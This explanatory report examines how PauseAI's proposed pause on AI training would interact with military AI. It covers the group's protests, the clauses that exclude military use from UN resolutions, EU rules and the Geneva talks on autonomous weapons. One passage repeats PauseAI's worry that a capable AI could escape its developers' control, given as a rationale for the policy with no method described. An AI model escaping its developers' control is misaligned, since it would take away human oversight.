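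Until then, PauseAI wants to enforce a pause by ordinary means, such as inspecting data centres and chip factories, tracking the specialised chips used for training, and monitoring energy use. PauseAI's *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* says that economic sanctions may be enough to punish a country that breaks the treaty. It adds that military intervention "might be necessary in extreme cases", which means armies might have to enforce the pause as well as obey it.

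### Four military systems under a pause

A pause would probably not cover a loitering munition that searches for human bodies. PauseAI says it does not want to restrict the image classifiers in self-driving cars, and software that recognises pedestrians is technically close to software that a drone could use to target soldiers.

Such programs also take little computation to train. The MIRI draft would have officials monitor training runs of 10²² operations or more, which it estimates would take 16 H100s, Nvidia chips that AI companies use in large numbers, about a week. At that rate, the same chips would need about a thousand weeks to reach PauseAI's limit. Training a vision model small enough to run on a drone's onboard computer would almost certainly fall below both thresholds.

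The pause would also not cover the automatic ship's gun, since it can work without any trained model. Sexton and Carneal point out in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons 101* that autonomous weapons predate the computer era.

Whether a pause would affect target-ranking software depends on the type of model it uses. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, distinguishes traditional models, which developers train for a single task, from foundation models, which learn broadly and can then be adapted by armies. A program that only scores people on their phone records and movements could be a traditional model, which a pause would not affect. If the software uses a large language model to read intercepted messages, the army could not replace that model with a more powerful one during a pause.

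PauseAI leaves "narrow" undefined because it expects developers to stretch any definition, and relies on the three conditions instead. An army therefore could not exempt a very large model from the pause by calling it a targeting tool.

The pause would most affect the language model for intelligence work, a kind of system US forces already depend on. Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* reports that Claude played a central role in US operations in Iran and helped to analyse large amounts of data for strikes. PauseAI's proposal regulates training and deployment but has no provision for models already in service, so the Pentagon might keep its current version of Claude but not get a better one.

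A stricter treaty could also ban that model. The draft treaty in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) would forbid states to possess or use any system trained with more than 10²⁴ operations. An army would have to delete its leading language models, but its small drone programs would remain legal.

These results are almost the reverse of those under the weapons treaties. Stop Killer Robots and the ICRC would ban the munition and leave the language model to other rules, while PauseAI would stop the next language model without restricting the munition. A pause would do very little, at least directly, for someone whose main worry is a drone that hunts people.

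A pause might affect armed forces indirectly. PauseAI suggests that governments consider limiting progress in chip design and manufacturing, to prevent people from eventually being able to train a superintelligence on a home computer. Depending on how governments wrote them, such limits might also slow improvements in the small computers that drones carry. Engineers use general models to write software, presumably including weapons software, and a pause would deny them better models. But a defence ministry that cannot buy a stronger general model might spend the money on narrow systems instead. Nobody has tried a pause, so it is hard to say which effect would be larger.

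### Why armies could not be exempt

Many laws on AI exempt the military, and governments negotiating a pause would surely ask for the same exemption. It would ruin a pause on training, although it would leave intact most of a ban on a particular use, such as face recognition by shops.

PauseAI fears that a sufficiently capable system will escape its makers' control. The danger would be the same whether the makers worked for a company or a defence ministry. Miotti's draft therefore bans development above its limit for "civilian or military" purposes.

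A military exemption would also give governments and companies a way to evade the pause. AI companies already have defence contracts, and a government that wanted to stay ahead could pay them to continue training. Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre and estimate how much computation is going on, but civilian and military training use the same chips, and the owner could refuse inspection by calling the work secret. Rival governments would expect this and keep training too.

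PauseAI itself warns that a badly enforced international pause might be worse than none, because only the least cooperative developers would continue. A treaty with a military exemption seems to be that kind of pause.

The IAEA is an awkward model on this point. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty lets five countries keep nuclear weapons, and the IAEA does not inspect their military programmes the way it inspects civilian sites elsewhere. That arrangement has probably limited the number of nuclear powers, but an AI agency on the same terms would leave the United States and China, which have the strongest AI companies, free to continue AI development by classing the work as military.

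Sceptics think the military value of AI makes a pause unworkable. In the Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026), researchers repeat an argument they had published earlier in the journal *Telecommunications Policy*. They doubt that rivals such as the United States, China and Russia trust each other enough to stop, or would let foreigners inspect their most advanced technology. Each would have a strong incentive to break a pause, because the leader in AI gains, or believes it gains, a military advantage.

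PauseAI accepts part of this. It does not expect any country to give up a competitive advantage alone, so it asks for a treaty instead of national pauses. The two sides disagree about whether inspection can replace trust. PauseAI's best evidence is that a few countries control the supply chain for advanced chips, so a state would struggle to build a large secret data centre without buying from them. But those countries include the United States, one of the states the inspectors would most need to watch. PauseAI claims only that tracking chip sales would detect "at least some" secret development, which may not be enough for a general who fears losing a war to a hidden system.

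On China, PauseAI replies that a government so concerned with control should also want to restrain AI it cannot predict. Its *FAQ* says that China was the only country to mention a possible pause when the UN Security Council discussed AI safety in July 2023. Mentioning a pause in a debate, however, is a much smaller step than opening military data centres to inspectors.

### What PauseAI wants from the UN

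In 2024 PauseAI hoped that leaders would agree on a treaty at one of the AI safety summits that Britain began in 2023. By February 2025 it was complaining that three summits had produced nothing binding, and that treaty-making was slow and prone to vetoes. It now asks for a new, fast process that is "impervious to vetoes by any single country".

The same text calls the involvement of the United States and China crucial. Majority voting can stop either country from blocking a proposal, as the General Assembly's votes on autonomous weapons show, but it cannot make either of them sign. A pause fails if one leading country keeps training AI models, so either country's absence would do about as much damage as a veto.

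PauseAI has nevertheless taken its case to the UN. In July 2023 it called protests outside the British foreign ministry to urge the Security Council to pause the largest training runs, although five countries hold a veto on the Council. It cancelled a protest planned for that month at the UN headquarters in New York, and has since announced a candlelit vigil there.

PauseAI appears to have made no public statement on the clauses that exclude military AI from the UN's general AI resolutions. Its 2026 list of its web pages ranges from lobbying guides to advice on flyers, but no title mentions military AI or the exclusion.

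PauseAI's proposal suggests that it would object to excluding military AI from a UN panel's remit. A panel that may study only civilian AI cannot warn governments about a dangerous model in a defence ministry's data centre, and any inspection agency that grew out of the panel might have the same limit. But PauseAI might decide that challenging the exclusion can wait. Companies train most of the largest models and sell them mainly to civilians, so a civilian body can already discuss the systems that worry the group most.

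### The protest at OpenAI in 2024

PauseAI made its clearest demand about armed forces through a protest outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters on 12 February 2024. In its call to attend, PauseAI (2024) said the protesters would demand that OpenAI end its relationship with the Pentagon and accept no military clients. It explained that on 10 January OpenAI had deleted the part of its usage policy that ruled out "military and warfare" uses, without announcing the change, and that a week later TIME reported that the company was taking on the Pentagon as a client.

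PauseAI organised the protest with No AGI, which opposes building human-level AI at all, whereas PauseAI would accept it once it is safe. The technology news site VentureBeat reported that dozens of people gathered as employees were leaving work and urged them to quit.

PauseAI's proposal does not include ending a contract with the Pentagon, and ending one would not slow the training of any model. The protesters connected the contract to their case for a pause by arguing that a company that can revise its ethical and safety limits "out of convenience" "cannot be trusted" with other limits either. Holly Elmore, who led the protest for PauseAI's American branch, told VentureBeat that the limit on military work seemed "a really important boundary". She compared the deleted wording with Sam Altman's assurance in June 2023 that OpenAI's board could fire him, which proved unreliable that November.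 She concluded that AI companies need external regulation.

This argument applies to all voluntary limits, including those unrelated to war, and does not show that military use is wrong. A company that promised in its policy to serve any army, and always kept that promise, would satisfy the protesters' reasoning while doing the opposite of what they asked. The argument has held up rather well as a case for binding law, though. In February 2026 the Pentagon rejected Anthropic's limits on military use, a decision that Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) treats as a sign that the US military is unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards.

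### The London march of 2026

In 2025 PauseAI campaigned mostly on other matters. Its British chapter got 63 UK politicians to sign a letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments, and helped arrange a parliamentary debate on AI safety. In December the group called a protest in Amsterdam against ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, for supplying companies trying to build superintelligence.

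PauseAI's largest protest took place in London on 28 February 2026, the day the war on Iran began. PauseAI UK organised it with Pull the Plug, a new British group that campaigns against the harms of existing AI products, and smaller groups such as Assemble, which promotes citizens' assemblies. According to PauseAI's press release (2026), more than 300 people walked from OpenAI's London office to those of Google and Meta. Pull the Plug counted 500 people over the whole day, which included a discussion meeting after the march.

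The marchers wanted the heads of AI companies to say publicly that they would support a pause. PauseAI's sign-up page explained that a company would have to pause only if all the others paused at the same time, with independent auditors monitoring "each company and country". Read literally, that wording would include armies, but neither the demand nor the press release mentioned them.

Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reports that Irina Tavera, PauseAI's organising director, discussed the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in a speech and stressed the dangers of autonomous weapons. The marchers the reporter asked about the dispute had not been following it, though the reporter had expected everyone to be talking about it.

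PauseAI UK's review of the year describes killer robots as an important concern in their own right and as "a good stepping stone" towards discussing the risk of extinction, because people find them easier to imagine. This is closer to a strategy for recruiting supporters than to a policy on weapons.

### Should the campaigns join forces?

According to Transformer, research by Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, found that autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make people see AI as a threat. This suggests PauseAI could recruit more people by talking about weapons, but it does not show whether those people would support a pause.

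Da Rui and Fournes write in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* that Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with PauseAI but asked it to show more public support. Da Rui and Fournes help to lead PauseAI and wrote the article to raise money, so they had reason to tell this story. It is still plausible that a politician who agrees with a campaign needs visible public support, and a diplomat who privately favours a weapons treaty may need it too.

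The two causes also share some concerns. *Military Artificial Intelligence as Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* examines swarms of autonomous weapons and six ways that AI in or around nuclear forces could make nuclear escalation more likely. People who fear extinction and people who defend the laws of war can both want AI kept out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, whose signatories include Nobel laureates and former heads of state, lists nuclear command and lethal autonomous weapons among its examples of possible limits, but leaves the choice of limits to later talks between scientists and diplomats.

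The Future of Life Institute published an open letter on autonomous weapons in 2015 and, in 2023, a letter asking for a six-month pause. In *Statement from Max Tegmark on the Department of War's ultimatum* (2026), the institute's chair praised AI companies and researchers who had insisted on meaningful human control over killing, and asked lawmakers to put that limit into law. The institute calls for a pause and for human control in separate documents, so a government can accept one without the other.

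A merger would be harder, because neither side's demand would deliver what the other wants. Amnesty International's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026) calls on companies and states to stop supplying AI for the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it. A pause would leave today's models in the kill chain. Companies that met Amnesty's demand in full could still train ever stronger models for civilian customers. Privacy International (2026) told a UN meeting on military AI in June that states should ban autonomous weapons that lack meaningful human control or that target people. Such a ban would not slow the development of general AI either.

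Each side also has reason to fear that the other will drown it out. One marcher complained in *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* (2026) that most of the London speeches were a "generic lefty anti-big-tech thing", with only a few references to extinction. In the discussion afterwards, extinction came first in a long list of worries that also included an unwanted AI button in WhatsApp. PauseAI UK says the two main groups turned out in equal numbers, but a commenter who had looked at the sign-ups guessed that Pull the Plug's supporters outnumbered PauseAI's three to one.

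A full-time PauseAI volunteer replied that the march was aimed at journalists and the general public, that more people had come, and that the message had lost little clarity. One march is too little evidence to settle the disagreement, and news about Iran and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic also competed for press attention that day. The organisers' own theory partly supports the complaint. Da Rui and Fournes argue that a movement cannot rally behind a list of policies and "needs one clear, defensible demand", and PauseAI UK considers its name a safeguard against watering that demand down.

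Campaigners against autonomous weapons might make the same complaint in reverse. In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024), Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues observe that these weapons had lately received less attention than superintelligence, although their danger requires fewer assumptions about future technology. A joint campaign that used killer robots mainly to introduce the risk of extinction would worsen that imbalance. It might also reduce the humanitarian groups' credibility with diplomats who take the laws of war seriously but regard superintelligence as science fiction.

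Partners can also cause other problems. In November 2025 PauseAI added a note to its page about the OpenAI protest, condemning threats of violence that it linked to No AGI's organiser and stressing that he had never been a member of PauseAI. Da Rui and Fournes now refuse to ally with anyone they expect to foster violence. WILPF opposes all war, so it would have difficulty with a partner prepared to enforce a treaty by military intervention.

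PauseAI could offer a partner little money. It had spent less than $600,000 in its first three years, and da Rui and Fournes wrote in 2026 that its funds would last until October. It could offer volunteers in more than 15 countries and some experience in mobilizing them for street protests. Humanitarian groups have years of experience in drafting treaty language and know the diplomats in Geneva.

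For now, the two sides probably gain most by cooperating on single demands that both already support, such as keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions, while keeping their treaty proposals separate. The demand that OpenAI stop working with the Pentagon was one example, since a peace group could have joined that protest without taking a view on superintelligence.

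## How the UN's general AI resolutions exclude military use

The UN General Assembly passes two sets of resolutions on AI. The general resolutions cover AI's risks, its effect on human rights and poorer countries' access to it, but exclude military use. Resolutions on military AI go through the First Committee, which handles disarmament. Campaigners who object to this exclusion will be told that the First Committee deals with military use, so they need to know what both sets of resolutions contain.

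The two most important general resolutions are 78/265 and 79/325. The General Assembly passed 78/265, its first resolution on AI, in March 2024 after the United States proposed it. In August 2025 it passed 79/325, which created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Panel's 40 experts summarise research on AI in a yearly report. At the Dialogue, governments, companies and civil society meet for up to two days each year to discuss AI policy.

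### Where to find the limit

A resolution opens with a preamble, whose unnumbered paragraphs give the background and begin with words such as "Recalling". The numbered paragraphs that follow set out the Assembly's actions and begin with verbs such as "Decides" or "Requests". A busy reader who skips to the numbered paragraphs of resolution 79/325 would find a Panel that assesses AI's "opportunities, risks and impacts", and a Dialogue whose topics include safe systems, human rights and human oversight. None of the twelve numbered paragraphs mentions armed forces.

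According to the first paragraph of the preamble to the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the resolution and the activities of the two bodies it establishes concern only the "non-military domain" and leave out AI "for military purposes".

Diplomats use a resolution's preamble to interpret the rest of the text, even though a preamble imposes no obligations and Assembly resolutions do not bind states. If the Panel announced a chapter on targeting software, any government could object by citing the preamble's exclusion of military use. Such an objection would matter because the Panel depends on the Assembly for its future.

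Resolution 78/265 excludes military AI in the sixth paragraph of its preamble, as *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution* (2024), a note for the American Society of International Law, points out. The resolution is about "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI systems, and for the resolution's purposes that phrase covers only systems in the non-military domain. Every later recommendation about such systems therefore excludes military systems.

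Conversely, the UN General Assembly's first resolution on military AI, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (79/239, December 2024), "does not cover artificial intelligence in the civilian domain".

| Resolution | Date | What the clause limits | Domain covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78/265 | March 2024 | The meaning of "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI systems | Non-military |
| 79/239 | December 2024 | The resolution | Military |
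| 79/325 | August 2025 | The resolution, the Panel and the Dialogue | Non-military |

None of the three resolutions defines "military", so its meaning is open to dispute. In 79/325, "for military purposes" seems to refer to how a system is used. An intelligence officer who uses a large language model to summarise intercepted messages has a military purpose, even if the company that trained the model for the general public did not. On that reading, the Panel may study almost everything about the model except its use by armies. It could report how often such models invent facts in their summaries, and defence ministries could read that report.

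"Non-military domain" is vaguer than wording that refers to "purposes". A government that wanted to restrict the Panel could argue that a model belongs to the military domain once a defence ministry has bought it. Campaigners who want the Panel to cover as much as possible should therefore rely on the word "purposes".

### How the limit entered the 2025 text

The phrase came from the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital policy that the Assembly adopted in September 2024. The Compact also called for the Panel and the Dialogue. A late draft, the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024), limited all the Compact's commitments to "the non-military domain".

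Even people who followed the talks closely could miss the phrase. In late August 2024, Karakhanyan (2024) asked on an internet governance mailing list what it meant, and another member, Kiki Fong Lim, had only just noticed it in the preamble. Lim traced it to the previous draft, where it appeared four times and limited only particular activities, such as training and technical help. In the new draft, it limited the whole agreement.

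The UN ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain led the talks on the Panel and the Dialogue, which began in January 2025. After the first consultations they issued the *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (United Nations, 2025), dated 28 February, which did not exclude military uses of AI. They wanted the Panel to look ahead and give "early warnings on rapidly evolving AI technologies", a task that would have been hard to limit to civilian products.

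A full draft followed on 19 March and a revision on 15 May, according to the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue*. On 4 June the ambassadors circulated the second revision, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), which limited the two bodies to non-military uses. Global Partners Digital, a human rights organisation that had tracked each draft, wrote in *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) that the opening paragraph "now limits" the bodies in this way, which suggests the limit was new.

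The wording at that stage was indirect, describing the Compact as an agreement about the non-military domain without mentioning the new resolution. A supporter of a broad mandate could still have argued that the Panel was a new body with its own scope.

The third revision of the United Nations draft, on 24 June, made that argument much harder. Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* lists among its additions a statement that the resolution focuses on non-military AI and "does not touch the development or use" of AI for military purposes. Independent experts might still have decided to study a subject the resolution did not cover. The fourth revision, on 17 July, ruled this out by extending the limit to "the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue". The Assembly adopted the sentence almost unchanged on 26 August.

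### Who wanted it

An American official told reporters that the Biden administration had decided to leave military applications out of the 2024 resolution and discuss them on a separate track, according to Roll Call's *UN passes US-led resolution on AI technologies* (2024).

The United States had drafted the 2023 Political Declaration on military AI alone and was collecting endorsements for it, which reached 54 by 2024. A UN resolution that covered military use would have let all 193 member states, including Russia and China, renegotiate the same subject. Protecting the declaration would have been a good reason to exclude military use, though the official did not give it.

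The answer for 2025 is less clear. In their covering letter to the second revision, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025), the two ambassadors in charge, wrote that they had drawn on member states' edits and their own proposals for bridging disagreements, but they did not attribute any edit to a particular country. The original phrase may not have needed any one government to push for it, since every government had already accepted it in the Compact. It is harder to explain why the clause was tightened in June and July unless someone pushed for it, because ambassadors rarely make a clause stricter twice unless somebody is unhappy with it. Naming the United States would still be a guess, since by then it had a different president and a different policy on the UN.

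The resolutions probably exclude military use because diplomats expected it to make the talks fail. Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) lists military applications among the parts of AI that are "already too politicized for multilateral progress".

### What the digital rights groups objected to

Soon after the Assembly adopted 78/265, nine organisations published a response, Derechos Digitales' *Joint statement*. The signatories were:

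- Access Now
- ARTICLE 19
- the Association for Progressive Communications
- Derechos Digitales
- Digital Action
- the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law
- Global Partners Digital
- the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law
- Privacy International

These groups work mainly on digital rights and civil liberties. Stop Killer Robots, WILPF and PauseAI did not sign the statement, so it can't be taken as the view of the peace movement or of campaigners for a pause.

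The nine groups welcomed most of the resolution, particularly its call on states to "refrain from or cease the use of" AI systems that are impossible to operate in line with human rights law. But they were "deeply concerned" that it separated military from civilian AI, and gave three reasons.

They argued that blanket exemptions for the military and national security are inconsistent with international law. This seems too strong as a criticism of resolution 78/265, which is a set of recommendations. The laws of war and human rights law still apply to the armies it leaves out. The objection is stronger against binding legislation, where an exemption removes a duty that would otherwise exist.

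They also wanted the standards of safety and trustworthiness to apply to military AI "as much if not more than" to civilian AI. This is hard to dispute, since a faulty targeting program can kill people within minutes. The Assembly partly met the demand nine months later in resolution 79/239, which described responsible military AI as "human-centric, accountable, safe, secure and trustworthy", in much the same terms as the civilian text. However, 79/239 is weaker than the civilian text because it does not call for states to stop using systems that cannot comply with the law. The Assembly affirmed that international law applies to military AI and encouraged states to assess its implications.

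Their last objection, the most durable of the three, was that no standard separates the civilian and military domains, especially for dual-use systems, which have uses in both. For example, US forces have used Claude to analyse data for strikes, and office workers use it to write emails.

Global Partners Digital raised the point again in June 2025, warning that the draft risked "the exclusion of many dual-use AI systems", with clear implications for human rights. In September, the British think tank Chatham House said the exclusion raises questions about how the new bodies will treat dual-use technology, but it did not call for the clause to be removed.

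### How two European texts draw the line

The joint statement cited the European Union's AI Act as a warning because of its loopholes for police, migration control and national security authorities. But the Act deals with dual use more carefully than the UN does. It exempts AI systems sold or used *exclusively* for military, defence or national security purposes. It still covers a system sold to both hospitals and armies, or a military system later put to civilian use.

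This rule settles a question that resolution 79/325 does not, but it doesn't help people who worry about warfare, because a supplier can avoid the Act by building a separate version only for armies. Those are the systems that campaigners most want to regulate. The exemption applies whether the user is an army or a private contractor.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted the first binding international treaty on AI in May 2024. The treaty excludes all matters of national defence, with no test for systems that have several uses. Governments also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, but those activities must still comply with international law, including human rights obligations.

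The AI Act and the treaty create legal duties, so excluding military use from them matters more than excluding it from a UN resolution. Neither had a companion text for armies when governments adopted it, whereas the UN at least has military AI on its agenda.

### Did leaving armies out produce agreement?

The best defence of the exclusion is that it allowed every country to agree. The Assembly adopted both 78/265 and 79/325 without a vote, and 78/265 had more than 120 co-sponsors and the support of Russia and China. About three months after 79/325, governments voted on a resolution about military AI, and the United States and Russia opposed it. If 79/325 had covered military AI, both would probably have objected to it too.

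The agreement did not last. When the Assembly appointed the Panel's 40 members in February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Broadband Breakfast's *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'* (2026) reports that only the United States and Paraguay voted against.

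A deeper split followed in November 2026 over a Russian draft on the UN's role in discussing non-military uses of AI in development. The Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic matters, approved it by only 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. The United States and the European Union objected on non-military grounds. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that the United States thought the draft favoured particular technologies, while the European Union accused it of pre-empting a separate UN process.

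| Decision | Date | Result | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78/265, civilian AI | March 2024 | No vote | Proposed it |
| 79/325, Panel and Dialogue | August 2025 | No vote | Let it pass |
| AI in nuclear command, First Committee | November 2025 | 115–8, 44 abstentions | Against |
| 80/58, military AI | December 2025 | 167–5, 5 abstentions | Against |
| Appointment of the Panel | February 2026 | Two votes against | Against |
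| Russian draft on civilian AI, Second Committee | November 2026 | 79–57, 47 abstentions | Objected |

Excluding military use was therefore probably necessary for agreement in 2024 and 2025, but it was not enough to preserve that agreement, because the United States now also opposes international governance of civilian AI. *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI".

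Campaigners could also ask whether unanimity was worth the narrower mandate. The Assembly decides by majority, so it could have created a Panel with a wider mandate despite a few objections, just as it appointed the Panel's members despite an American vote against them. But the UN expects voluntary contributions to help pay for the Panel, and one that examined military AI might have found fewer donors and less cooperation from governments. It would also have needed information that defence ministries keep secret, and without it might have had little to report.

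### What the separate track has achieved

When the Biden administration cited the separate track for military AI, little of it existed at the UN beyond the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons. The General Assembly took up military AI only in its 2024–25 session, and earlier discussions took place in smaller groups of states outside the UN, according to *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs.

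The Netherlands and South Korea proposed 79/239 to fill that gap. Only 31 states answered the secretary-general's request for views under that resolution, compared with 73 that answered a similar request about autonomous weapons in 2024. Bruun and colleagues take the difference as a sign that states have less developed positions on military AI as a whole. Campaigns could benefit from this, since a government without a position may be easier to persuade than one that has defended its position for a decade.

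The secretary-general, António Guterres, published the results in June 2025. The replies listed eleven priorities for further talks, including AI that directly supports combat, which would cover targeting software such as Maven. Guterres went further and recommended a "dedicated and inclusive process" on military AI.

The Assembly responded in December 2025 with resolution 80/58, which provided for three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026. It passed by 167 votes to 5, with the United States, Russia, Burundi, Israel and North Korea opposed. The United States had voted for the 2024 resolution. According to Klare's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025), it objected that the new text risked leading to "a global governance regime" with central control over a critical technology.

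The meeting was open to civil society and companies as well as states, but it had no power to negotiate. The disarmament office was to summarise the discussion for the Assembly's autumn session, where states could decide whether to continue. After two years, the track had produced a report, a short meeting and a summary. UN treaties often start with talks of this kind, but participants were still exchanging opinions while armies were already using the technology in war.

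The First Committee approved another text on the same day in November 2025 as the military AI resolution, this one on AI in nuclear command, control and communication systems, which warn leaders of an attack and carry their orders. It got less support, passing by 115 votes to 8 with 44 abstentions, and the United States and Russia again voted against it. The full Assembly then adopted it. The United Nations summary of that meeting records a demand that "human control and oversight" of these systems continue until countries have eliminated nuclear weapons.

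That demand is much firmer than anything in 79/239 or 80/58, and it concerns the use of AI that almost every kind of campaigner wants to prevent. But countries with nuclear weapons would have to carry it out, and the two with the largest arsenals voted against it. Klare cites both texts by their draft numbers, 46 and 56; number 46, on military AI, became resolution 80/58.

The other part of the track is the REAIM summits on military AI, which are held outside the UN. At the first, in 2023, 60 countries endorsed a call for responsible military use, including the United States and China but not Russia, according to *China, US and Other Nations Want Limits on Military AI*. China declined to endorse the next text in 2024. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, neither the United States nor China endorsed the declaration, and only 35 of the 85 countries there did, according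 to Free Press Journal's *US, China Skip Joint AI Warfare Pledge As Global Divide Deepens*.

The texts differed, so a fall from 60 to 35 does not prove that 25 governments changed their minds about military AI. According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, delegates said strained relations between the United States and Europe had made some countries reluctant to sign anything together. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but fear accepting them while adversaries do not. This dilemma makes even voluntary principles hard to agree on, and it would be a greater obstacle to a treaty.

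The Security Council also debated AI and peace in 2023, 2024 and 2025. Many speakers at the 2025 meeting, including South Korea's president, who chaired it, wanted rules on military AI. South Korea had not planned for the Council to decide anything, and the United States, Russia or China could have vetoed a binding decision.

The UN has a separate process for military AI, but it is less developed than the civilian one. On the civilian side, the Panel must produce a scientific assessment every year, and the Dialogue must meet every year until at least 2027. The resolutions on military AI created neither a body of experts nor a permanent forum, so diplomats have no UN panel to consult on questions such as how often officers overrule targeting software.

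### The Panel and the Dialogue at work

The Dialogue followed the clause at its launch in New York on 25 September 2025. Klare reports that delegates discussed AI's social, economic and scientific effects but not its military side. The Security Council had debated military AI the day before. Many of the same governments spoke on both days, but under different rules about what they could discuss.

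The Panel first met on 3 March 2026 (Oweke, *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*). Its co-chairs are Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist. When they appeared before the Assembly in June 2026, the Indian ambassador asked for "strict adherence to the agreed mandate, scope, and modalities" (Parvathaneni 2026, *Interactive dialogue by the co-chairs of the Independent International Scientific Panel*). The ambassador was mainly worried that the Panel would study risks at the expense of development, and did not mention armies. But any government that wanted to keep the Panel away from military AI could use the same argument.

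The Panel can still address security risks that are not military, such as a criminal using a chatbot to plan a cyberattack. Bruun and colleagues place it among the efforts to address the security risks of civilian AI. Its members also serve in a personal capacity, and the clause does not limit what they say outside the Panel. Bengio briefed the Security Council on AI and international security in September 2025, months before joining the Panel. Campaigners can invite individual members to speak on military AI even if the Panel as a whole cannot write about it.

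Governments will have a chance to change the clause in the session that starts in September 2027, when the Assembly reviews the Global Digital Compact and can revise the terms of both bodies. Before that, the co-chairs of the 2027 Dialogue in New York will consult governments on priorities for AI governance. Deleting the military limit would reopen the bargain of 2025, and the states that wanted the limit would presumably resist.

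Campaigners could instead ask for a rule like the EU's, under which a model with both civilian and military uses counts as civilian. The Panel could then examine such models without entering the argument about military use. Campaigners could also ask the Netherlands and South Korea to add a scientific panel to their next resolution on military AI. That would need only a majority, which both of the two countries' previous resolutions won.

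## Seeking a treaty by consensus in Geneva

Autonomous weapons have had a forum at the UN since 2014, long before other military AI had one. The parties to the CCW give their expert group a mandate, the group drafts a text, and the parties decide what to do with it, all by consensus. By September 2026 the group had agreed on a weakened text, but in November the parties could not agree to negotiate a treaty based on it.

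### Winning a mandate

A mandate is the parties' written instructions to the expert group. Diplomats argue over its wording because a government can object to any work that the mandate does not mention. In 2013 the parties asked only for an informal meeting "to discuss the questions" that autonomous weapons raised, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. They held informal meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and then set up the Group of Governmental Experts to continue the work.

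The drafting of treaty-like text began with a mandate from November 2023. A month earlier, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the president of the ICRC had jointly called for a treaty by 2026. The parties asked for less, telling the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025).

The Netherlands Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament's briefing *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* called this wording "a carefully crafted formula". An instrument can be a treaty or a political declaration, and elements are parts of one, not a finished text. The wording allowed for a treaty, so Austria, which wanted one, could accept it. Turkey could accept it too, although it told the group as late as September 2026 that the work should "neither serve as a step towards nor constitute the basis for" a binding instrument.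 Drafting could start because the formula put off the main disagreement for three years.

### Drafting the rolling text

The Netherlands chaired the group through its disarmament ambassador, Robert in den Bosch. In 2024 he turned governments' proposals into a draft, which diplomats call the rolling text because he kept revising it as governments commented. The group had only thirty days of formal meetings in three years, so he also held many informal consultations.

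Campaigners saw early that a draft could be useful even though nobody had agreed to negotiate. Before the March 2025 session, Article 36, a British organisation in the Stop Killer Robots coalition, sent delegates a briefing titled *CCW GGE LAWS 26 November 2024 draft of the 'rolling text'* (2025). Article 36 conceded that states had no mandate to negotiate a treaty, but expected work on a shared text to bring them closer on the rules a treaty would need. This was a sensible expectation, because a delegate who has to say what is wrong with a sentence reveals more than one who reads out a general position.

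The version of 18 December 2025, published under the expert group's official abbreviation as GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), has five sections, or "boxes":

- Box I describes an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention. This is the narrower wording that India, Japan and Singapore had wanted. It also includes the clarification of "lethal" that the ICRC had suggested.
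- Box II confirms that humanitarian law applies, and that its duties fall on people and states, not on machines.
- Box III contains the prohibitions and the rules on human control.
- Box IV deals with legal reviews, testing, training and bias.
- Box V deals with responsibility when something goes wrong.

Most of the prohibitions in Box III repeat existing law, which already forbids armies to use inherently indiscriminate weapons, whether or not they are autonomous. The ban on using a weapon whose effects the user cannot "anticipate and limit" is more helpful, because it gives commanders a test to apply to a particular weapon in particular circumstances. The practical limits that campaigners care about are those on the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks, but these follow the words "States should", which would not bind states even in a treaty.

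Stop Killer Robots commented on the draft box by box, sometimes on single words. Its *Statement on Box V*, delivered on 4 March 2026, welcomed the sentence that responsibility cannot pass to machines and, on the phrase "chain of human command and control", stressed that such chains must always be human. At an informal consultation the chair had held in January, some participants complained that agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability had disappeared, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*.

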